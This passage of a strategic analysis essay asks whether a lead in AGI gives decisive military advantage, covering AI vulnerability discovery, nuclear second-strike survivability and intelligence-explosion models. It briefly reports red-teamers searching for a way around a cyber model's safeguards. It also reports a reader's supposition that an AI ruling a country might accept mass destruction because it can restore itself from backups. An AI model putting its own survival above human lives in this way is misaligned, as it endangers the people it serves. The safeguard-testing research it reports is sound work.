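The leader might also plan further ahead. Pruet and colleagues describe operations, such as reorganising supply lines, with a "trap" structure, in which a move looks attractive and goes wrong only several decisions later. If a trap closes on the seventh decision and the follower can reliably think six ahead, a leader that improves from three decisions to six gains nothing from the trap, but one that improves from six to eight can set it without the follower noticing. Small gains in planning could therefore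 suddenly open up new options.

How far ahead anyone can plan depends on noise as well as intelligence. A supply network is fairly predictable, but a battle may become unpredictable after two or three decisions, no matter how good the planner is. A follower that knows it is outclassed can also refuse tempting moves, though it will miss some real opportunities.

Prepared defences are harder to overcome with better planning, but a leader could also develop new weapons. In the First World War, trench lines defeated many offensives before armies found ways through them, partly with tanks and partly with new artillery and infantry tactics. Armies then developed anti-tank weapons. An AGI that more quickly found weapons capable of breaking current defences would give its holder a period of superiority. How long that lasted would again depend on how quickly each side could design and produce new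 weapons.

### When a slightly weaker follower can hold out

Better AI helps a follower's defence as well as a leader's attack, so the outcome depends on which of the two is easier. Let k be the number of units of attacking effort it takes to overcome one unit of defensive effort, counting better AI as more effort. An attack succeeds if:

attacker's effort / defender's effort > k

If a leader has 20 per cent more effective effort than the follower, the ratio of the attacker's effective effort to the defender's is 1.2 when the leader attacks and about 0.83 when the follower does.

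| Balance of attack and defence | Leader attacks follower | Follower attacks leader |
|---|---|---|
| Defence much easier (k = 3) | Fails | Fails |
| Evenly balanced (k = 1) | Succeeds | Fails |
| Attack much easier (k = 0.5) | Succeeds | Succeeds |

When the leader's advantage in AI is small, it matters less than the balance between attack and defence. A 20 per cent lead, for example, makes a difference only when the two are evenly balanced. If defence is much easier, the follower is safe even with worse AI. If attack is much easier, both sides can hurt each other, and the leader's better AI does not protect it. A leader with four times the follower's effort, however, could break through the strong defences in the first case and hold off attacks in the second.

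AI could change the balance between offense and defense. Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions that make good use of advanced AI to become even harder to take. If AI strengthened defense in most fields, AGI would make both sides safer from invasion, and the leader would gain less from being ahead.

Some defences hardly depend on the defender's intelligence, such as nets against drones, air gaps around computers and, in the extreme case, a surviving nuclear arsenal.

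A follower may also discover the leader's secret methods independently. Pruet and colleagues cite public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication, which the British signals agency GCHQ discovered and kept secret for years before others described it openly. They suggest that a good enough AI could find such technological secrets without spying. A follower whose AI was six months behind might therefore rediscover the leader's newest defence or attack about six months late.

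### A head start in cyber security

Cyber security is the best place to observe this contest, since defenders can design and distribute a fix without building anything physical. Weisiger considers it the most promising field for AGI and notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong incentives to use its full arsenal.

An attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could misuse, and an exploit, which is a working way to misuse it. Defenders fix the flaw with a patch, which users must then install.

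In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to defenders first, because it expected similar capabilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to gain a durable advantage before then. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's launch page, lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use.

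This was a lead among companies, not states, but it resembles what proponents expect an AGI leader to do. The size of the lead is disputed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

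The advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview was better at judging which flaws were serious and raised fewer false alarms, so people wasted less time checking its reports.

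By mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) was citing outside tests that put OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber level with Mythos. Epoch AI found large gaps between Mythos and GPT-5.5 on harder tests, and explains that some comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Either way, OpenAI was at most months behind.

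According to Quinn, the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable simulated networks, but the UK's AI Security Institute could not determine whether it could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. This evidence does not refute Weisiger's point about prepared defences, at least for this generation of models.

Full restriction lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June. As a safeguard, separate AI systems screen for requests about cyber security and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those safeguards. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around the safeguards and found none, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. From then on, the defenders' head start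 depended on the safeguards holding and on no rival releasing an equally capable model without them.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Glasswing soon had too few people to check and repair what the model found. According to the May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Of 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source software, 75 had patches. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

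By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 629, or 12 per cent. Both sets of figures understate the repairs, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The November total includes many reports that no outside expert had checked.

Organisations that own their code can fix vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects can. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, and that companies using another Claude model patched over 2,100 in three weeks. Open-source repairs seem to take longer because they usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process.

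Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. The leader's AI can find 95 of them, and the follower's AI can find 90 of those 95. If the follower patches all 90, the leader can still exploit five. If the follower patches only half of what it finds, the leader can exploit 50. Finishing the repairs the follower already knows about would remove 45 of those 50, while matching the leader's AI would let it find and patch only the other five.

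The follower's position also improves as flaws become scarce. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl's code and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI. One program is weak evidence about others, but this result suggests that thorough use of weaker tools can leave a stronger one with little to find. However, an attacker may need only one flaw, so a few left in an important system could still be enough for an attack.

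Most software is far from that condition. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports that prominent security experts expected AI to favour attackers for about two years, because it finds flaws faster than defenders can respond. Anthropic expects the advantage to move to defenders eventually, as developers use such models to catch flaws before releasing their software. If both are right, a new lead would be most useful for attack just after it appeared, and a follower that survived the first years would face a weaker threat.

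Faster repairs also carry risks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Between 12 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix gaps found by AI caused the disruption. A leader that rushed to strengthen its defences could therefore cause some of the damage it feared from a rival.

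### Strengthening everyone's defences

Much of the software that Glasswing repairs is used worldwide. A patch for the Linux kernel protects Chinese servers as well as American ones once their operators install it. Using a lead this way makes the leader safer without necessarily making the follower more vulnerable.

A leader that keeps a software flaw secret to use in a later attack leaves its own banks and hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds it. It could secretly repair only its own copies, but the repairs become harder to hide as the number of machines grows. This problem does not arise with software that only the rival uses, so a lead would be easier to exploit against specialised military systems than against common operating systems.

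Fixes also outlast the lead that produced them, because a flaw that defenders have removed is gone even if the follower later acquires an equally good model. Mathematical proof could broaden this benefit. In formal verification, developers state precisely what a program must never do, and a computer checks a proof that the program never does it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Such work previously took experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

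The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program vast numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. A proof can cover every input within stated limits, including those no test has tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test entry points for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux and a type of processor called RISC-V.

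A correct proof holds however intelligent the attacker is. Checking a proof takes far less ability than finding it, so a follower could rely on one that its own AI could not have produced. Proofs are the clearest way for a small lead to lose its value in attack, because even a better model can't find flaws in what a correct proof covers.

Attackers can still look outside those limits. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to deciding what to prove and how to model the system. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify genuine websites. A proof that the library never crashes would not have ruled out this flaw.

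## AGI and the survival of nuclear retaliation

A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, is the closest military equivalent to a mathematical proof of security. A leader can't conquer a follower that has one without risking its own cities, even if the follower trails in drones, code-breaking, factories and AI itself. If AGI took this ability away, the follower would have little other protection.

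Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in the Lawfare essay *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops AGI first. In their view, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if deterrence holds, but if it fails, one country could demand tribute from the rest or annex them.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in November 2025, that deterrence has never required economic parity. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's output. Yet the United States has little success in coercing Russia or North Korea on matters their leaders care about.

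A nuclear arsenal leaves a country's lesser interests exposed. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A leader could also try to weaken a nuclear rival through many small demands, none worth a nuclear war. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* discusses this approach and its main danger, which is that nobody can predict which demand the rival's leaders will treat as a threat to their survival.

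Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence. In Situational Awareness, he suggests that better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines, that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and that the leading side could field thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough, but he does not work through the engineering for any of these ideas. Goldstein and Salib reply that he could be right, but that people who discuss AI often imagine systems for which no problem is too hard.

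Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways the leader could block nuclear retaliation. It could destroy the rival's weapons, stop the order to fire them from getting through, or intercept them in flight.

### Finding and destroying hidden forces

Missile silos are hard to destroy but easy to find. The forces most likely to survive an attack are submarines at sea and, in Russia and China, missiles carried on trucks, because they can hide. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find them all and destroy them at almost the same time.

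Submarines have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and it arrives distorted and mixed with the noise of shipping. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater.

AI could combine faint signals from sonar, detectors of the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and satellite radar used to search for surface wakes. It could also steer underwater drones that follow a submarine after another system has found it. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could also improve magnetic detection by helping researchers find materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. Superconducting sensors are exceptionally good at detecting magnetic disturbances, and such materials would make them more practical to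 deploy in large numbers. Researchers are using AI in this search, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026.

The submarines in the same paper's scenario of tenfold faster progress in undersea sensing are the Columbia class, the next generation of American missile submarines. Before the last of them was first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level that planners would have expected at the end of its service life. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, of how badly a design meant to stay hidden for decades could suffer if research sped up. Even a century's worth of scientific progress would not expose submarines until the new sensors were built and deployed. Faster research would also produce quieter submarines and better decoys for any state that had it, so the danger is greatest for a follower whose own research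 has not sped up.

Specialists who have studied the known detection methods are less worried. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to process sonar recordings offered a real improvement, though a small one. Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Both judgements rest on technology that people can now foresee. They are therefore good evidence that submarines will not suddenly become easy to find at the ordinary pace of progress, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AGI compressed a century of progress into a decade.

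*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026), by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed case on the other side. It proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to spot the wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites that could detect even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. The radar satellites would also find missile trucks, so the same system would expose two deterrents at once. This kind of correlated failure did the most damage in the toy model of three deterrents.

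Pimpale concedes that satellites would reveal a submarine's position only for a moment. If a target can move in any direction, the area it might be in grows with the square of the time since the last sighting:

area = π × (speed × time)²

A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of 314 square kilometres after one hour, and about 11,300 after six. AI that cut the delay between detection and strike from six hours to one would shrink this area 36-fold, a large gain for an attacker with a limited number of warheads to cover it. Doubling the submarine's speed would make the area four times larger. The same reasoning applies to missile trucks, although they have fewer places to go because they keep mostly to roads.

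Missile trucks look like a good problem for AI in other ways. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them for training data. But crews can hide the trucks under bridges and in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* modelled several sensing technologies working together and found that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep the missiles survivable today.

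Many of the defender's options are cheap and need no advanced AI. It can hang nets over roads, build fake launchers, jam sensors, play submarine recordings underwater, and keep its submarines near its own coast, where they are easier to protect. The Modern War Institute essay suggests underwater drones that adjust their signatures to imitate a missile submarine. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, likewise expect the technologies that threaten hidden forces to offer new ways to deceive those searching for them.

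These measures help only if the defender is using them when the attack comes. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible kind, because Russia and China then keep their missile trucks in garrison and most states have only a fraction of their submarines at sea. Defenders could send out more of both, which costs money and wears out crews but requires no new technology.

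### Stopping the order to retaliate

A state can retaliate only if it detects the attack, decides to respond and gets the order to the people who launch the missiles. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American network for doing this, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. An attacker that disabled enough of them could prevent retaliation without destroying the missiles.

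AI could help track mobile command posts and target satellites, but Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for it to threaten a country's ability to retaliate. He admits that outsiders can hardly assess this risk. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though an attacker might get into the systems that transmit launch orders.

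Other parts of the network would be hard to disable however good the attacker's software was. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and might survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The curvature of the Earth limits how far away radar can track an airborne command post. An intruder would probably also need to keep access to the rival's network until the day of the attack, and a rival that found the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to begin.

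A cyberattack is more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, but even a short delay could help the attacker. According to Pimpale, submarines could fire missiles on low trajectories that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. Confusing the warning system for another half hour might let the attacker destroy silo-based missiles that would otherwise have been launched.

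The defender can arrange in advance for retaliation if an attack kills or cuts off its leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Goldstein and Salib add that the United States, where only the president can order a launch, could give that authority to more people if it feared assassination by drone.

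Such arrangements cost little and make killing the leadership much less useful, but they also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that states are more likely to take dangerous risks with automation when they doubt their ability to strike back. A leading state that came close to disarming its rival could therefore make that rival quicker to fire, perhaps by mistake.

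### Intercepting the missiles

Most land-based missiles would take under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, at about 20 times the speed of sound. A defence has to detect and track them, tell the warheads from the decoys, and hit the warheads. AI could speed up the tracking and identify decoys better, and it might help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors. But it would need reliable data on decoys to recognise them, and rivals can hide their decoy designs or stage misleading missile tests.

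The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. Winter-Levy cites talk of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an expanded system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not one the size of Russia's.

A defender can avoid the decoys by hitting a missile soon after launch, before it has released any. That requires interceptors in orbit, and at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and that a modern missile with a faster ascent would take many times that number. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) gives a range of several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds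 of billions of dollars. The defender must then keep replacing them as they fall out of orbit.

Pimpale's main argument is that AI could reverse these economics. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The side building missiles can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the follower's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would pass to the side building interceptors.

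But that comparison assumes one interceptor per missile. Stopping one Hwasong-18 would take 1,600 orbital interceptors, which would cost $160 million at $100,000 each. The same constellation could also stop missiles launched from elsewhere, so the cost per missile would be lower if launches were spread around the world. But a follower would have a strong incentive to launch its missiles together from one area. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which at 1,600 per missile could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched this way.

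Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in the cost of developing and making military hardware by the mid-2030s, and uses the hundredfold fall in price only as an illustration. As evidence, Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require AI to remove most of the cost of production, which includes materials, components and physical labour. Pimpale thinks much of this cost could shrink too, because expensive components often contain cheap parts and a lot of testing and design.

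Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal city. A state could also smuggle weapons into a rival's territory in advance. Goldstein and Salib describe an even more desperate option, in which a state threatens to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil, hoping that the prospect of nuclear winter would deter an attacker its missiles could not reach.

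### What a nearly perfect attack leaves behind

An attack can succeed by ordinary military standards and still fail to disarm the follower. The number of surviving warheads is:

survivors = warheads × (1 − share destroyed)

| Share of warheads destroyed | Left from 300 | Left from 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 60 |
| 95% | 15 | 30 |
| 99% | 3 | 6 |

China has about 600 warheads. A follower with half as many would have 15 left after an attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them, and each could destroy much of a city.

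Missile defence could then intercept some of the surviving warheads. If the leader fired its 44 interceptors at 15 warheads, with a 55 per cent chance of success per shot, one or two warheads would get through on average, and there would be about a 79 per cent chance that at least one did. If only three warheads survived, it could fire 14 interceptors at each and would almost certainly stop them all. But if each of the three came with nine decoys that the defence couldn't recognise, the chance of at least one warhead getting through would rise to about 70 per cent. These figures assume that the interceptors fail independently, and a shared fault would make the defence less reliable.

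The warheads are also spread unevenly, which averages don't show. A single submarine can carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker that misses one boat may leave a large part of the arsenal untouched. If the 300 warheads were separate targets, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of destruction, the attacker would have only a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. A 90 per cent chance would require about 99.96 per cent reliability against each.

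A few surviving warheads can deter because the leading state has so much to lose and, being already ahead, often has little need to gamble. Winter-Levy describes a split in nuclear policy over whether the number of surviving warheads matters. Most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little if the rest can still devastate the attacker. The American government has long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy, found it plausible that a leader would regard an attack with five weapons very differently from one with 300.

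AI could move the leading country a long way along that scale without giving it a perfect strike. How far it must move before it would attack depends on what its rulers value. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* objected that an AI in charge of a country might accept 99 per cent destruction, since it could restore itself from backups. The author replied that a democratic United States would not attack China with new AI-enabled weapons unless basically certain of avoiding a catastrophic response, but that an authoritarian state might accept larger losses.

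### Time to adapt and the problem of testing

Almost all the defender's responses take time. Winter-Levy therefore compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the defender adapts. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union adapted slowly, but the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

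An AGI leader might open a wider gap. Pimpale estimates that it could go from a sufficient lead in AI to a disarming capability in two to five years. Much of what it would need, such as thousands of satellites or a vast network of ocean sensors, would be visible during construction, and the follower could start adding warheads and decoys long before the leader finished. Winter-Levy is more concerned about a software advance that extracts more from intelligence the leader already collects. Such an advance could come quickly, and the follower might not know that its forces had become easier to find.

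Followers also differ in how well they could use the warning. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China will keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces as the United States improved its ability to attack them. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no capacity to compete in AI, so its arsenal might only delay the loss of its deterrent. Small nuclear powers would be even more vulnerable. On this view, a follower's ability to retaliate is most secure if it stays fairly close behind in AI, and a very large lead could eventually undermine even a large arsenal.

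It is harder to judge whether any leader would trust such calculations. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would believe it. A leader could check part of the claim in peacetime. Stefanick assumes that satellites can see submarines in port or on the surface, so a navy could track a submarine for weeks and check whether it returned where the AI predicted. Years of correct predictions would be strong evidence, unless the rival had noticed the tracking and was saving its best decoys for a war.

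The leader can't check the strike itself in this way. It can't try its malware on the rival's real command network without risking war, and a simulation would include only what its spies had learned. It also can't rehearse destroying every submarine, truck and silo within a few minutes, or know beforehand whether a submarine commander would carry out sealed orders.

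## Self-improvement and the growth of a lead

A follower can protect its nuclear forces with decoys, extra warheads and more patrols if it has time to prepare them. The faster the leader's technology improves, the less time the follower has. AGI could make the leader's progress much faster by doing AI research, because better AI would do more and better research, which would produce still better AI.

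Older technologies have also helped to improve themselves, as when engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. But people had to do much of the work, and the number of researchers grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If current trends continued until AI's research effort matched that of humans, AI's effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year. That figure is the product of a tenfold annual gain in how efficiently models run and a 2.5-fold annual increase in the computing power available to run them.

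The second of these factors requires new chips, but a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace, would need only existing hardware. It could therefore unfold in months, and rivals watching for new data centres might see nothing unusual.

### How the feedback loop works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, provides the most widely used model of this process. The model starts with a single AGI that writes one research paper a month. The discoveries in two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AGIs. The next doubling takes more papers, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

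If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AGIs need three months to write six papers, and the four AGIs that follow need 4.5 months to write 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the first doubling takes two months, the second 1.5 months and the third about 1.1. If this pattern continued forever, progress would become infinite after eight months, so something outside the model must stop it before then.

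Eth and Davidson capture the difference in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. "Cumulative" means all the research that anyone has done so far. If S is the level of software and R is cumulative research, then:

S ∝ R^r

A new ability counts as a doubling of S if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as running twice as many copies would. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of new research per month is proportional to S. Combining the two relationships gives the growth equation:

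growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

Software growth speeds up as software improves when r is above 1, slows down when r is below 1, and continues at a constant exponential rate when r is exactly 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Five doublings improve the software about 30-fold, which takes ten months in the first case and ten and a half weeks in the second. Self-improvement that is slowing down can therefore still be very fast for a year.

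### Estimates of r

Researchers can already estimate r from how much human research past doublings took, without waiting for full automation. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for how much data certain game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

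These figures mostly measure how efficiently developers can reach a fixed level of performance, so they leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools. Eth and Davidson think each omission could as much as double r, and their best guess is 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made these gains while their supply of computing power was growing, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth.

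The final range includes values above and below 1, so we can't tell from the historical data whether the loop would accelerate. The inputs are also crude. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in the field, which is a poor guide to how good they were or how many experiments they could run. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it.

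In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from chips and software combined.

### How a constant lead becomes a larger gap

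The follower may stay exactly six months behind throughout and still fall much further behind in capability. If software doubles at a steady rate:

capability gap = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

If software doubles in quality every six months, roughly the rate Eth and Davidson estimate for recent years, a six-month lead makes the leader's software twice as good as the follower's. If it doubles every two months, the same lead makes the leader's software 8 times as good, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as good.

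With a factor of 64, the leader gets 64 times as much cognitive work out of each chip as the follower does. If the follower had four times as many chips, the leader would still do 16 times as much cognitive work in total. Its weapons would not be 64 times as good, because weapons also depend on testing and manufacturing, and many problems can't be solved by more thinking.

One objection is that the follower will enter the same loop later and make the same gains. The growth equation can show how much this helps the follower. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes one month, the follower starts the same process six months later, and software can't improve more than about 1,000-fold (ten doublings) on existing chips.

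| Value of r | Gap when the follower starts, at six months | Gap at one year | Gap at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14-fold | 3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 64-fold | 16-fold | None |
| 3 | 1,000-fold | None | None |

A more explosive loop produces a larger gap that closes sooner. With r at 3, the leader reaches the limit in under three months and can't improve further, so the follower catches up before the end of the ninth month. Raising the limit would widen the gap but barely prolong it, because the last doublings take almost no time.

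Proponents of a decisive lead can accept all of this and still argue that six months with a thousandfold advantage is enough to do something irreversible, such as disabling the rival's AI programme or building so many chips that the rival never catches up. On their view, the feedback loop gives the leader an opportunity, and whether the lead lasts depends on the leader's ability to use it.

The follower might also improve more slowly than the leader. If it has half the leader's computing power and r is 1, its software doubles every two months while the leader's doubles every month. The ratio between them then doubles every two months until the leader reaches the limit, and the follower needs twice as long to get there. A difference in resources can therefore lengthen a lead that self-improvement alone would only widen temporarily.

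### Research also needs experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. This takes computing power, which a software explosion does not increase, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe this limit:

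software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same chips, ten times as much research labour would make progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it about 13 times as fast. If this product is the research input in Eth and Davidson's model, better software raises only the labour term. An explosion then requires r above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. The historical best guess of 1 to 4 includes values above this threshold, but those below it would now produce a fading loop.

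Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If software progress let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and turn to methods such as prompting that need little computing power.

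Small experiments help less if the important effects appear only in large models. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers working on a distant successor to GPT-4 might learn little from a model the size of GPT-3, and would need experiments nearly as large as the new system. The reply that small experiments can suffice is therefore good for improvements that work at every scale, but much weaker for new abilities that only the largest models have.

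### Harder ideas and slow steps

Ideas also get harder to find as a field matures. The growth equation already accounts for this through r, which measures how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. A doubling can take far more research than the one before and still arrive sooner if the AI workforce has grown by even more.

The main uncertainty is how long r would stay high. It must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably far away, based on a comparison between AI training and human learning. They estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, whereas developers were using close to 10^26 to train the largest models in early 2025. They expected training the first fully automated researchers to take much more than that, which would leave a lot of room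 to make training more efficient.

If the first automated researchers took only 10^26 operations to train, there would be less room for efficiency gains. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be a 100-fold improvement, or fewer than seven doublings. But the brain is not an upper limit, and estimates of how much computation it does are very uncertain.

Another objection is that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If AI did 90 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times faster, however good the AI became. *Writing vs shipping code*, which combines public data from the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's internal records, applies this reasoning to software. When the stages depend on one another, even unlimited automation of writing code brings only a finite gain in finished products.

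Full automation would remove the human steps, so Eth and Davidson start their model at that point. Before then, researchers would move to the tasks AI still could not do. If AI took over 95 per cent of the tasks, they could put 20 times as much effort into the other 5 per cent, but this would help only if more people could speed up those tasks. Adding people would not make a training run finish sooner, and it might not speed up agreement on the results.

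Training runs would remain a slow step even under full automation, since the largest can take months. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers would use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain for a larger model. They conclude that training time would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. That is plausible as long as efficiency keeps improving, but a delay would still matter to a leader only a few months ahead.

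### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

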